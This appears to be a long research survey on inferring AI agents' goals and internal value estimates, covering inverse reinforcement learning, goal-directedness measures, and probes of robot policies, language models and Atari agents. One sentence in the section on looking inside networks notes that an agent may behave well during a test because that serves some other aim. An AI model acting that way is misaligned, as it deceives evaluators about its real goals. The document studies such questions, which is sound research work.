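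An observer who can change the environment can learn more about an agent's goal than one who only watches. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) gives the example of an agent that takes the shortest path to square x of a maze from wherever it starts. The agent may care only about x, or it may also like square y, which lies on some of the shortest paths. Moving the walls can show which explanation is right. If the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four, it values y, and the observer can use the distances to estimate roughly how much.

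They proved that an observer who fully controls how actions lead from state to state needs only a few such experiments. The observer first pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay in one or switch to its partner. Each round halves the number of candidates for the best state, and the same procedure finds the worst. For every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there and a gamble that leads permanently to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. If the agent is indifferent at α = 0.3, the state's reward is 0.7 on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The observer searches for the point of indifference for all states at once, repeatedly halving the range of possible α for each. With d states and an allowed error of ε, the number of experiments grows as log(d/ε). For 100 states and an error of 0.01, about 21 are enough.

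The result requires the reward to depend only on the state the agent reaches, which rules out shaping. In the table's middle column, the reward for arriving in B is 10 from A but 0 from B, so no single number for B can represent it. Amin and Singh also assume that the agent acts optimally in every environment and that the observer sees its whole policy. The scale and zero point of the reward remain arbitrary, and no experiment can exclude a constant reward. For their agents with a bonus for random choice, Cao and colleagues proved that observing an agent under two discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, determines its reward up to an added constant.

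When the observer has less control over the environment, an agent's behaviour in a single environment can reveal very little about its goal. Amin and Singh simulated agents in ten-by-ten mazes where the observer could only place walls. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. Even with the most accurate of 1,300 ways of analysing a single maze, the largest error in the estimated value of any square averaged more than 5.

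A neural network suits this kind of experiment better than a person does, since researchers can restart it in any situation and read its action probabilities. The assumption of optimal behaviour is harder to satisfy, because a network may act well only in environments like those it was trained on. An observer who assumes optimality will interpret its mistakes in other environments as preferences.

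### Agents that do not choose as assumed

Any inference from actions to rewards needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how the agent's choices depend on its reward. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analysed the three most common ones:

- optimality: the agent always takes a best action
- Boltzmann rationality: the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ\*(s, a)), where Q\* is the action value under the best policy and β sets how reliably the agent picks better actions
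- maximal causal entropy: the agent maximises reward plus a bonus for random choice

They asked when an observer with the wrong model would still infer a reward with the right optimal policies. The optimality model tolerates no errors, while the Boltzmann model tolerates many, as long as the real agent tries every action sometimes and takes the best ones most often. If the inferred reward must also rank all the other policies correctly, the Boltzmann model tolerates only a wrong β, and the causal entropy model tolerates only a wrong size of bonus.

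None of the three can guarantee the right optimal policies if the observer assumes the wrong discount factor. Suppose an agent takes a reward one step away and ignores another four steps away, and either reward would end the episode. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 concludes that the distant reward is at most 1.37 times as large as the near one (1/0.9³). If the agent's real discount factor is 0.5, the distant reward could be up to eight times as large, so the observer may underestimate it. Skalse and Abate expect small errors in the discount factor to do limited harm, though their theorems do not cover this. An observer who knows that only one transition in the environment carries a reward can ignore the problem, because the discount factor then doesn't affect which policies are best.

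Behaviour alone is not enough to infer an agent's reward and behavioural model together, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe an agent as a reward R and a planner p that turns rewards into policies. For any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward. Reversing both the planner and the reward also leaves the behaviour unchanged, so an agent that competently seeks cheese acts exactly like one that hates cheese and always does the opposite of what would serve its goal.

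Preferring simple explanations does not help. A planner that ignores its reward and outputs the observed policy is hardly more complex than the policy itself, and the same is true of a short-sighted planner whose reward is 1 for whatever the agent does. Observing the agent in more environments does not necessarily resolve the ambiguity either. Armstrong and Mindermann were writing about human preferences, but their proof does not depend on the agent being human. They conclude that the observer has to add assumptions about the planner or the reward that cannot come from observation.

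### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

A more modest question is how far a particular goal helps to predict what an agent does. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, built a measure on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so is useful for prediction. The researcher posits a utility function U over outcomes. For each level of success an agent could have at U, the method constructs the most random policy that achieves it. In the standard setting these are the soft-optimal policies π_β, where a larger β means more reliable pursuit of U and a negative β means avoidance. The score is how much better the best of them predicts the agent's k possible actions than uniform guessing does:

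MEG = max over β of E[Σ (log π_β(a|s) − log(1/k))]

Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is summed over the agent's decisions. In an example from MacDermott and colleagues, a mouse finds cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction of its move has an average log probability of −0.50, against −0.69 for guessing, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions. A mouse that always moves away also scores 0.69, although they note that one could attach a minus sign to its score.

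If the utility function is unknown, the method searches a class of utility functions for the one that best predicts the agent's behaviour. The score depends heavily on which variables the class covers. Any deterministic agent scores perfectly for the "goal" of taking the actions it takes, and an agent may score close to zero if the class leaves out what it is pursuing.

The search can also settle on the wrong goal. In a small gridworld, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the rewarded region from one square to four and computed the optimal policy each time. The score for the true reward fell, because reaching a large region is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it. The score for the best-fitting utility stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest rewarded squares and so seemed to be pursuing only those. A similar problem arises when an agent can affect its final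 target only through some intermediate state, because it then scores at least as high for the intermediate state as for the target.

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) object that such scores do not measure an objective property of the agent. In a grid without cheese, a mouse searching for cheese and a mouse wandering about both score zero. If a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, random and optimal behaviour are again indistinguishable. These cases weaken the measure less than they appear to, because MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as evidence and say that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goal-directedness. An experiment cannot provide evidence of goal-directedness if the agent's choice makes no difference to the outcome.

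Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about granularity is more serious. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece, any cheese, something to eat now or something to keep for later. A researcher can test any two of these descriptions against each other by building an environment in which the mouse would act differently under each, but can always add another detail to the description. They conclude that the score describes how well a formal model fits the system.

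### Belief and desire

Even a precisely described goal can be hard to infer if the observer does not know what the agent believes. Suppose the cheese is on the right and the mouse walks left. Let p be the probability that the mouse assigns to the cheese being on the left, and let u be how much it wants the cheese, with a negative u meaning that it would rather avoid it. Going left is worth pu to the mouse and going right is worth (1 − p)u, so it goes left when

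u(2p − 1) > 0

A mouse may go left because it wants the cheese and thinks it is on the left, or because it dislikes the cheese and thinks it is on the right. If preference and belief are each coded as +1 or −1, any number of repeated trials reveals only their product. Observers usually assume that an agent believes what is in plain view, but a network may misread an image that is clear to a person. Moving the cheese helps rule out habit, but it does not distinguish a mouse that dislikes the cheese from one that wants it and consistently confuses left and right.

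An agent's behaviour has more possible explanations when other agents are present. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice competing for the cheese, one of which sees the other walk away from it. The mouse that walks away may be bluffing, or may have a poor sense of smell. To decide which, the observer has to model what each mouse believes about the other's reasoning, and the computation required grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

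Knowing what an agent wants is not enough to predict its behaviour in a new situation either, because its beliefs about cause and effect may differ from the observer's. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out how much uncertainty this leaves. They assume that the agent uses an internal model of the world to maximise a known utility. At first, they also assume that this model correctly predicts the results of every decision in training.

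One of their examples is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. In training, 40% of patients have a certain level of blood pressure. Treatment 1 cures all of these patients and treatment 0 cures half. The hospital then gives everyone a second drug that holds blood pressure at this level. The original 40% contribute 0.2 to treatment 1's overall advantage in cure rate. Nobody has seen the other 60% at this blood pressure, so the AI could believe that treatment 1 cures all of them and treatment 0 none, or the reverse. The advantage it expects from treatment 1 could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8, so the observer cannot tell which treatment it will choose.

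If the AI's beliefs match the training data only roughly, the range is wider. Bellot and colleagues obtained −0.55 to 0.88 for one allowed level of error. If the AI pursues an unknown proxy for health, every value from −1 to 1 is possible. The range narrows when the observer knows how closely the proxy tracks health, or has seen the AI handle related changes. Behaviour therefore constrains predictions, but how tightly depends on assumptions about beliefs and goals that behaviour alone cannot confirm.

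### The case for looking inside, and a reply

If a researcher could read the mouse's belief about where the cheese is, the inequality above would give the sign of u. A mouse that walks left while representing the cheese on the left presumably wants it. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) apply this idea in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* by scoring a language model's moves against beliefs decoded from its activations. They also point out that an agent may fail because it lacks ability, or behave well during a test because doing so serves some other aim. MacDermott and colleagues, whose own measure uses only behaviour, suggest that reverse engineering a network might reveal which variables its goals concern, in a way that remains valid when the environment changes.

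Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that researchers can find goals inside networks. They argue that different networks, or different parts of one network, may pursue the same goal by different mechanisms. Part of the goal may also lie outside the agent, as with a mouse that finds cheese by looking for something yellow. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two classification tasks and tried to tell from the raw weights which task each had learned. Their probes did no better than chance. This result is weak evidence about probes of activations, which are usually trained on a single network, using inputs whose contents the researcher knows. The mouse example is a better objection, but it concerns how to describe the goal. A researcher who found a representation of "something yellow" could still predict where the mouse goes, even when the cheese is white.

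A harder problem is that interpreting internal evidence also requires a model of how the agent chooses. Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed planner could exist inside a network. One network might store how desirable each square is and move towards high numbers, while another stores how undesirable each square is and moves towards low ones. A probe could find the same kind of feature in both, with opposite signs, and researchers could not tell from the numbers alone which squares attract the agent. To infer a desire from a decoded belief, they must assume that the agent acts on that belief and tends to choose actions it believes will bring about what it wants. This assumption is weaker than optimal behaviour, and researchers can test part of it by changing the stored belief and seeing whether the agent's path changes.

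## Probes trained on returns and on temporal-difference errors

Klassert's notes proposed fitting a probe either to the returns that follow each state or to the temporal-difference errors between successive states. Other researchers have done both, on robot policies and language models much larger than the game-playing agents Klassert had in mind. Their probes often predict reward well. It is less clear whether the predictions draw on the network's own estimate of value, and some studies control for this much better than others.

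### Robot policies that learned by imitation

A vision-language-action policy takes camera images and an instruction, such as to push a plate, and outputs movements for a robot arm. It learns by copying recorded demonstrations, so its training doesn't require it to estimate its chance of success. In *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026) tested whether such policies contain an estimate anyway.

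They took 1,400 recorded attempts, both successes and failures, at the simulated tasks of a benchmark called LIBERO-Goal. For a successful attempt lasting T steps, the probe's target at step t was

vₜ = 0.99^(T−1−t)

and for a failed attempt it was 0 throughout. These are the discounted returns for a single reward of 1 at the end of a success. In an attempt that succeeds after 150 steps, for instance, the target rises from 0.22 to 1. The probe was a weighted sum of a network's activations. Zhang and colleagues fitted it on some attempts and tested it on others, then repeated the test with whole tasks held out.

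The table gives R² for the best layer of each network. R² is the share of the variation in the targets that the probe's predictions explain. OpenVLA, Pi0.5 and Pi0 are robot policies. DINOv2 is a vision model that learned from images alone, and CLIP learned to match images with captions. The random projection combines its inputs using untrained random weights.

| Source of the features | R², new attempts at known tasks | R², unseen tasks |
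|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Pi0.5 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| DINOv2 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| CLIP | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Random projection | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Pi0 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| The robot's readings of its own position | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Fraction of the attempt completed | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The fraction completed explains almost nothing, but it is a weak baseline because it does not separate successes from failures. The number of steps taken might be a stronger baseline. Most successes finish within 150 steps and attempts can last 300, so a frame from step 200 probably comes from a failure.

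Zhang and colleagues ruled out this explanation by comparing only frames from the same task and time step, in pairs whose targets differed by at least 0.2. At step 50, for example, the target is 0.61 for an attempt that will succeed after 100 steps and 0 for one that will fail. The probe on Pi0.5 gave the better frame the higher score in 92% of pairs, averaged over ten versions of the probe. Because the task and time step are the same within each pair, the probe must be detecting something else, most likely in the scene. Accuracy was 50% when the researchers randomly swapped which frame of each pair counted as better, but this adds little evidence because any probe would score about 50% on that test.

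### Whose value the probe reads

A probe on DINOv2's activations reached 0.69, even though DINOv2 has never controlled a robot and has no goals. The activations encode where the arm and the objects are in the images, and the probe learns from the outcome labels which arrangements tend to precede success. The probe therefore cannot be reading DINOv2's estimate of its own chances of success.

The same could be true of most of what the probe finds in Pi0.5. Even the random projection reached three quarters of Pi0.5's score, and Pi0.5's lead over DINOv2 is only 0.05. Training on robot data may produce that lead by helping the network represent grippers and plates better. Zhang and colleagues take the similar scores of so many networks as evidence that the signal is not a quirk of one model. But if networks with no goals contain the signal too, we learn little about what a policy is pursuing by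 finding the signal in it.

Another difficulty is that value depends on the agent's own policy. All the networks in the table were scored against the same recordings, so the targets reflect the value of whichever policy was acting in those recordings, under a reward the researchers chose. They cannot match the values of every network's policy.

Pi0.5's highest-scoring probe also used its vision encoder, which processes the images without receiving the instruction. Later layers do receive it, so Zhang and colleagues tested probes there by changing the instruction while keeping the image the same. If these probes estimated how well the robot would do at its assigned task, their output should usually fall when the instruction no longer matches what the arm is doing. The output was higher with the original instruction in 54% of cases for one probe, 45% for a second probe on the same layer, and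 37% for a probe on an earlier layer. For the first probe, the figure was 91% for putting wine on a rack but only 9% for opening the top drawer. The instruction affects the output, but not in the consistent direction that a value estimate would require.

Zhang and colleagues report the matched-pairs test only for Pi0.5, so it does not establish whether the probe uses more than a description of the scene. If DINOv2 ordered the pairs nearly as well, such a description would be enough to explain the 92%. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), which studies language models, applies a stricter standard than most work of this kind. It counts a probe as using information in the activations only if the probe meets a stated margin, and it records smaller differences as failures even when they are statistically distinguishable from zero. A margin over DINOv2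 would be a natural standard for robot policies.

Pi0 is the exception among the policies, with an R² of only 0.07 on unseen tasks. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its representation is so specialised for producing actions that it has lost information about outcomes. This would fit the theoretical point that a policy can choose well without storing value. However, a single network is weak evidence, and the closely related Pi0.5 did not show the same loss.

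The probes also transferred poorly on other benchmarks. On RobotWin, a probe on Pi0.5's vision encoder scored 0.87 for new attempts at known tasks but −0.85 for unseen tasks, which is much worse than always guessing the average. A general estimate of how well things are going should transfer better, so the probe seems to have learned what success looks like in each task separately.

### Choosing the robot's actions with the probe

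Zhang and colleagues next used the probe to help choose the robot's movements. Every few steps, Pi0.5 proposed 16 candidate movements. The researchers ran each candidate's first five actions in the simulator, recorded the result, and reset the simulator. If any candidates completed the task in those five actions, the researchers chose the one with the highest probe score among them. Otherwise, they put the probe's score and the simulator's reward on a common scale, added them, and chose the candidate with the highest total.

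| Task | Episodes per method | Policy's default choice | Random candidate | Selected candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push the plate | 300 | 26.7% | 33.7% | 44.3% |
| Put wine on the rack | 300 | 35.7% | 36.0% | 44.0% |
| Open the middle drawer | 150 | 38.7% | 37.3% | 39.3% |

On the plate task, choosing a candidate at random raised success by 7 percentage points. A selector that used the probe together with the simulator's success signal and reward added nearly 11 more. Looking five actions ahead and taking any candidate that succeeds could help even without a probe. The study didn't test a selector that uses only the simulator's signals, so the probe's share of the gain is unknown.

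Even if the whole gain came from the probe, it would not show that the policy evaluates its options, because the researchers' selector used the score and the policy's own way of choosing actions stayed the same. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the policy does not fully use the information they found. Their method takes more than twenty times as long per episode as the policy's default choice, and they present it as a diagnostic tool.

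### A TD probe on a language model

When a language model solves a maths problem, one can treat the text so far as the state and the next token (a word or part of one) as the action. If a correct final answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the value of a state is the probability that the model will go on to answer correctly. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, trained a probe V to predict this from the activations of a single layer. Their loss is the sum, over an answer of T tokens, of

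- [γV(sₜ) − V(sₜ₋₁)]² for each token
- [r − V(s_T)]² at the end, where r is the reward

The discount factor γ is 0.99999, so discounting hardly matters. Only the last term of the loss uses the correctness of the answer, and the other terms propagate it back towards the question. *The LLM Already Knows* (2025) had used almost the same loss to estimate how difficult a question is for a model. Xu and colleagues' probe is a small neural network with 1,024 hidden units, so it can do more computation of its own than a weighted sum.

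Next, Xu and colleagues looked for the part of the layer that the probe relied on. They call each number in the layer's output a neuron. For each neuron, they added up the absolute values of the weights connecting it to the probe's hidden units, then removed the neurons with the smallest totals. They measured the probe's accuracy with AUC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a question the model will answer correctly than to one the model will get wrong. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. AUC stayed roughly constant until fewer than 1% of the neurons remained. They named these remaining neurons *value neurons*, by analogy with cells in animal brains.

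The probe's predictions are modestly accurate when it is given only the question, with an average AUC of 0.67 across four models and two benchmarks. Question length scored 0.62, a linear probe on the full layer 0.60, and the models' stated confidence 0.52. For the smallest model, question length predicted results better than value neurons did on both benchmarks. Xu and colleagues reported their method's scores using the number of neurons that worked best, which favours the method somewhat. At the end of an answer, when the whole solution is available, AUC was mostly above 0.8.

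Reinforcement learning does not seem to have created these neurons. When Xu and colleagues selected the top 1% of neurons in a base model and in a version later trained with reinforcement learning, the neurons common to both made up 28% of the combined set, compared with 0.5% expected by chance. The base model had no rewards of its own to predict, but it may have learned to distinguish easy questions from hard ones while it was trained to predict text.

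As a reason to look for value, Xu and colleagues cite the formula that links a soft-optimal policy's action probabilities to Q(s, a) − V(s). For a language model, this formula is really a reason to look for TD errors. Adding a token leads to exactly one next state s′, and no reward arrives until the answer is complete. Without discounting, Q(s, a) is therefore equal to V(s′), and the formula becomes

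τ log π(a|s) = V(s′) − V(s)

The right-hand side is the TD error. A soft-optimal model's token probabilities therefore reflect how much each token changes its prospects, but don't determine how good those prospects were at the start. Most tests of value neurons were done at the start.

Xu and colleagues also searched for TD errors. They paused an answer at each paragraph break, let the model finish it several times, and used the share of correct completions as the value at that point. They then trained a second probe to predict the change in value from one break to the next, keeping only changes larger than 0.3. The rank correlation between predicted and measured changes was 0.28, averaged over the layers of one model, and it dropped to 0.15 when they included changes above 0.1. Using the probe to choose among four possible continuations at each break still improved accuracy on the MATH500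 maths problems. Averaged over three models, accuracy was 72.3% with the probe and 66.1% with a random choice. No simulator or answer checker helped with the choice, so this is better evidence for the probe than the robot experiment is.

### Removing the value neurons

To test whether the model's performance depends on the value neurons, Xu and colleagues set the top 1% in a layer to zero and measured accuracy on MATH500. They did this separately for four layers of a seven-billion-parameter model, which scored 75.2% when unmodified.

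| Neurons set to zero | Average accuracy over four layers |
|---|---|
| Value neurons | 20.3% |
| Random neurons | 74.6% |
| Neurons from a probe trained to predict the next token | 76.4% |
| Neurons with the largest weights in the layer | 71.6% |
| Neurons chosen by Wanda, a method for shrinking networks | 65.8% |

The effect is very large. In one layer, accuracy fell to 1.2%. But this drop only shows that the model's accuracy depends on these neurons, which could be doing something other than estimating value.

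Xu and colleagues therefore tested whether the damage was specific to reasoning. Removing the value neurons from one layer reduced accuracy by 38 percentage points on MATH500, 40 on another set of maths problems and 16 on science questions. Accuracy rose by 3.6 points on one test of factual recall and fell by 3.0 on another. They take this as a sign that the neurons may be related to reward.

The length of the answers could also explain the difference. Suppose the damage causes a fatal mistake in 0.2% of tokens. A five-token factual answer would contain no fatal mistake 99% of the time, but a 500-token solution only 37% of the time. The model would fail at maths and pass at recall even if the neurons had nothing to do with value. A better control would be a task that requires long, accurate output but no judgement about whether the work is going well, such as copying a text.

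Xu and colleagues also caution that the selected neurons may overlap with the few neurons in language models whose activations are unusually large. Setting those neurons to zero can disrupt all later computation. In one layer, they compared the value neurons with four groups chosen by existing methods for finding such outliers. The most damaging group reduced MATH500 accuracy by 9.4 points, compared with 38.2 for the value neurons. This makes overlap a less likely explanation in that layer, but they still list it as unresolved, along with whether probes trained on different answers would select the same neurons. They call the interventions preliminary and do not claim conclusive causal evidence.

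### TD errors in a model that learns from its prompt

A language model can also learn from rewards described in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025) studied how Llama 3 70B does this in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*. For each of the model's 80 blocks of layers, they trained a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that reconstructs a layer's activations from a set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They gave the autoencoders no rewards or values, then searched the features for any that rose and fell with the quantities in a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

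That algorithm is Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of the return for each action in each state. After every step, it moves the estimate by a fraction of the TD error, so an unexpected reward raises the estimate. The error shrinks with repeated experience.

In the first task, Llama chose left or right, arrived at an apple or an orange, chose left or right again, and received points. It played 100 runs of 30 episodes each, and its choices in the first seven episodes were random. Llama often found the best sequence, but a smaller version with eight billion parameters stayed near chance. Q-learning predicted Llama's choices better than an otherwise identical algorithm that ignored future rewards, and much better than one that predicted Llama would repeat its earlier actions.

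The feature that best matched the TD errors of Q-learning was in block 34, with a correlation of 0.58. It jumped when the researchers changed the rewards or the outcomes of actions partway through a run, as a TD error should. When they switched off this feature alone, Llama earned fewer points and its choices resembled Q-learning less. Multiplying the feature by −10 weakened the correlations of later layers with both action values and TD errors. As a control, they switched off the block 34 feature with the lowest correlation with TD errors, and Llama's choices did not become less like Q-learning.

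This is stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy, because the intervention changed a related internal quantity as well as the score. But the control could be better, because a feature with a low correlation might be rarely active, and switching it off would then do little regardless of its meaning. A fairer control would be a feature with similar activity but no relation to TD errors.

In the second task, Llama read a record of a Q-learning agent moving through a five-by-five grid and predicted the agent's next move, but took no actions itself. The agent gained 1 point at the goal and lost 1 point on every other square. Llama predicted the same moves less accurately when the researchers replaced the rewards in the record with random ones, so it was using the rewards. Features in several blocks had correlations of at least 0.75 with the agent's TD errors. Switching off four of these features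 made Llama's predictions considerably worse, whereas switching off control features had little effect.

The quantities in this task belonged to the agent in the record, since Llama received no points and had no target in the grid. Llama represented something like that agent's value because doing so helped it predict the text. A researcher who finds a value representation in a language model therefore also has to determine whose value it is, which could be the model's own, a character's or a user's.

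The third task contained no rewards. Llama read a sequence of 401 words produced by a random walk on a network of 15 nodes, which formed three clusters of five, and predicted the next word. TD learning can be useful here too, because an algorithm can learn how often each node will be visited in future, with later visits discounted, by correcting each estimate with the next one. This produces a table of expected visits called the *successor representation*. Features in Llama had correlations of up to 0.62 with this table, compared with 0.49 for a table of single steps. The correlations were 0.60 for TD errors and 0.18 for simple surprise at the next word. Switching off the best TD feature reduced Llama's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9% and distorted the arrangement of the clusters in the following block. Perfect knowledge of the network would give an accuracy of only about 25%, since the walk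 chooses at random among several neighbours.

The third result complicates the search for value because it shows that a network can contain TD errors even in a task without rewards. The expected number of visits to a node satisfies TD consistency if each visit counts as a reward of 1. A probe trained only for TD consistency could find 15 such quantities in this task, one for each node.

### Returns or TD errors

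Both methods estimate the same quantity when rewards are known. In *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved this for tasks that end in success or failure. The probability of success at one step equals the average probability at the next. A model recovers the correct probabilities if it is fitted backwards from the known outcomes, with each step fitted to the finished estimates for the next. Fitting every step directly to the outcome would also recover them, given unlimited data.

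With limited data, the main difference is noise. If an attempt has a 50% chance of success, its outcome has a variance of 0.25. This is the sum of the variances of the changes in the probability of success at each step. If the uncertainty resolves evenly over 100 steps, the first change has a variance of 0.0025, so using the correct probability at the next step as the target gives a hundredth of the outcome's variance.

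But temporal-difference (TD) training relies on the probe's own estimate of the probability at the next step, which may be wrong. *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (2025) states that one-step TD estimates have the lowest variance and the highest bias, while full returns have no bias but more variance. Zhang and colleagues trained their robot probes on returns because they did not want the probe's success or failure to depend on an unstable learning method. With 311,719 frames, they could tolerate the extra variance.

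Xu and colleagues prefer TD errors for a different reason. They argue that a probe fitted to final rewards could rely on fixed properties of the question, whereas TD learning enforces consistency from step to step. The squared loss does not have this advantage if training adjusts both outputs in each difference. The table compares three probes, without discounting, on an answer with 100 states, where the outcome has even odds for the first 50 states and is certain afterwards.

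| What the probe outputs | Sum of squared TD errors | Mean squared distance from the return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for 50 states, then 0 or 1 (correct) | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 for all 100 states | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 for 50 states, then a steady drift towards 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 0.166 |

The second probe's output depends only on how hard the question is, which is the kind of fixed property that worried Xu and colleagues. Its TD loss is the same as that of the correct values. The third probe has a much lower loss, because squaring penalises one large change more than many small ones. Fitting the return, by contrast, gives the correct probe the best score. The TD loss can also distort the value at the start when right and wrong answers differ in length. If the coin toss happens on the first token and wrong answers are three times as long as right ones, a starting value of 0.75 gives the lowest TD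 loss, even though the chance of success is 0.5.

Holding the later output fixed while adjusting the earlier one avoids these problems in principle. Wu and colleagues do something close to this when they train a network to predict a robot's success, using a second, slowly changing copy of the network to supply the targets.

Neither method removes shortcuts in the data. If long questions tend to be hard, question length predicts the return and also satisfies TD consistency within each answer. Matched comparisons and baselines, such as an untrained network or one with no goals, help with both methods. TD fitting doesn't reduce the need for reward labels either. It uses the outcome once, at the end of each attempt, while return fitting copies it to every step. Without that final label, a probe that always outputs 0 would have zero loss under Xu and colleagues' objective.

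### The objection to using true rewards

The reader who regarded the Pong study's use of true rewards as a kind of cheating would object to all three of these studies for the same reason. Zhang and colleagues labelled attempts as successes or failures, and Xu and colleagues labelled answers as right or wrong. Demircan and colleagues trained their autoencoders without labels, but they selected features by comparing them with an algorithm that received the rewards. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a reward signal and that they have not tested it on open-ended writing, where such a signal is hard to obtain.

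The seriousness of this objection depends on what the researcher wants to find out. Reward labels are legitimate if the researcher knows the agent's goal and wants to find where the network represents its expected return. If the goal is unknown, a researcher who uses reward labels is assuming the answer. Suppose a robot was rewarded for pushing a plate but learned to move its arm towards anything shiny, and the plate was always the shiniest object in training. A probe trained to predict successful pushes could score well on this robot, because the activations encode where the plate is. The same kind of probe would even score well on DINOv2, an image model that has no goal in the task. A good fit to the researcher's reward is therefore compatible with almost any goal, or with no goal at all.

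A researcher could use the rule that Wu and colleagues proved to search without labels for a feature that does not drift on average and that ends each attempt at one of two extremes. This search would find forecasts, but the forecast of whether the agent will reach its goal might be one of many, because the proof works for any event that has either happened or not by the end of an attempt. The probability that the arm will finish on the left side of the table follows the same rule as the probability of success, and so does the probability that the answer to a maths problem will be an even number. Farquhar and colleagues found a corresponding weakness in the CCS loss, which cannot single out truth among two-way properties.

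A label-free test thus also needs a condition that connects the forecast with the agent's choices. If the forecast is of a goal, the actions the agent chooses should tend to raise it more than the alternatives would. Researchers could test this by restarting the environment from the same state, trying other actions and comparing the forecasts. Zhang and colleagues made a similar comparison with 16 candidates, but they used the simulator's reward, which this test would not need. Klassert's assumption that a good policy outperforms noisier copies of itself is a version of the same idea. The condition excludes the parity of a maths answer, at least for a model that has no preference between odd and even. But if skilled attempts also finish sooner or involve smoother movements, forecasts of those side effects would pass too.

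Before relying on such a test, researchers could try it on agents whose goals they know, using the rewards to check the result but not in the search. The most informative agents would have opposite goals in identical surroundings. Han and colleagues (2026) built such agents in *How's it going?*, although their search used reward labels. They trained a language model to move through a maze of emoji without emotional associations, in which one emoji earned a reward, another a penalty and a third almost nothing. From the trained model's activations, they calculated one direction for moves onto the rewarded emoji and another for moves onto the penalised one.

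The maze study had two controls that the robot study lacks. The first repeated the calculation on the model before training. The directions from the trained model tracked the maze's goals in that model but not in the untrained one, so the appearance of the symbols could not explain them. The second control swapped which symbol earned the reward and which the penalty. The effects stayed the same, whereas they would have reversed if the probe had only learned to recognise a symbol. The directions also distinguished right from wrong answers to maths and general-knowledge questions, even among answers given with similar confidence, although no such questions had been used to find the directions.

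Han and colleagues suggest that the directions form an axis representing how well things are going for the model's goals. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, accepts that the internal states found in this and two related studies affect behaviour, but argues that the evidence does not establish what function they serve. They might instead correspond to preferences, judgements about what is good, or the portrayal of a character. In the maze agents, too, a direction that separates rewarded from penalised moves could encode either the model's prospects or the judgement that a move was correct. The two coincide in a maze where reaching the rewarded symbol is the only thing to get right.

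## Value estimates and saliency maps in Atari and similar games

Many agents that play video games have an output trained to estimate value. The robot policies and language models had no such output, so researchers had to look for value among their activations. With a game-playing agent, they can start with that output and study what raises or lowers the estimate and whether the agent's choices depend on it. Much of this work uses games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s, and in most of them the agent plays alone.

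### Value estimates in deep Q-networks

In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues trained deep Q-networks (DQNs) on seven Atari games. A DQN receives the last four frames of the game and outputs an estimate of each possible action's value, which it learns through Q-learning. Apart from occasional random moves, the agent takes the action with the highest estimated value. That highest value is also the network's estimate of the state's value.

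In Seaquest, where a submarine shoots at enemies, the DQN's value estimate jumped when an enemy appeared, peaked just before the shot hit, and then fell back. A value estimate should behave this way because it predicts future reward, and the reward for the hit is no longer in the future once the shot lands. A DQN has no separate policy, so its estimates affect what it does, but its choice depends on the differences between the estimates for each action, not on the overall level of the value curve.

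In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) studied how an agent's value estimates relate to the rest of its network. They recorded 120,000 game states with the activations of the last hidden layer, then drew a map that placed states with similar activations close together. They coloured each point by the network's own value estimate, which came from its trained output.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks at the top of the screen. A good strategy is to dig a tunnel at one side so that the ball gets above the bricks and hits many in a row. The network's value estimate rose gradually as the tunnel deepened and was highest when it opened. A bug in the emulator sometimes let the ball through an unfinished tunnel, and the network also gave those states high values. The estimate therefore reflected what was about to happen, not just how many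 bricks were missing.

In Seaquest, the value estimates followed the submarine's oxygen and the number of enemies, but they did not rise when the agent had picked up a diver. This is partly correct for this agent, because the game rewards a rescue only after the player has collected six divers, and the agent never collected more than two. But a diver also allows the submarine to surface for air without losing a life. The agent behaved differently once it had a diver and learned not to surface fully without one, even though having a diver barely affected its value estimate.

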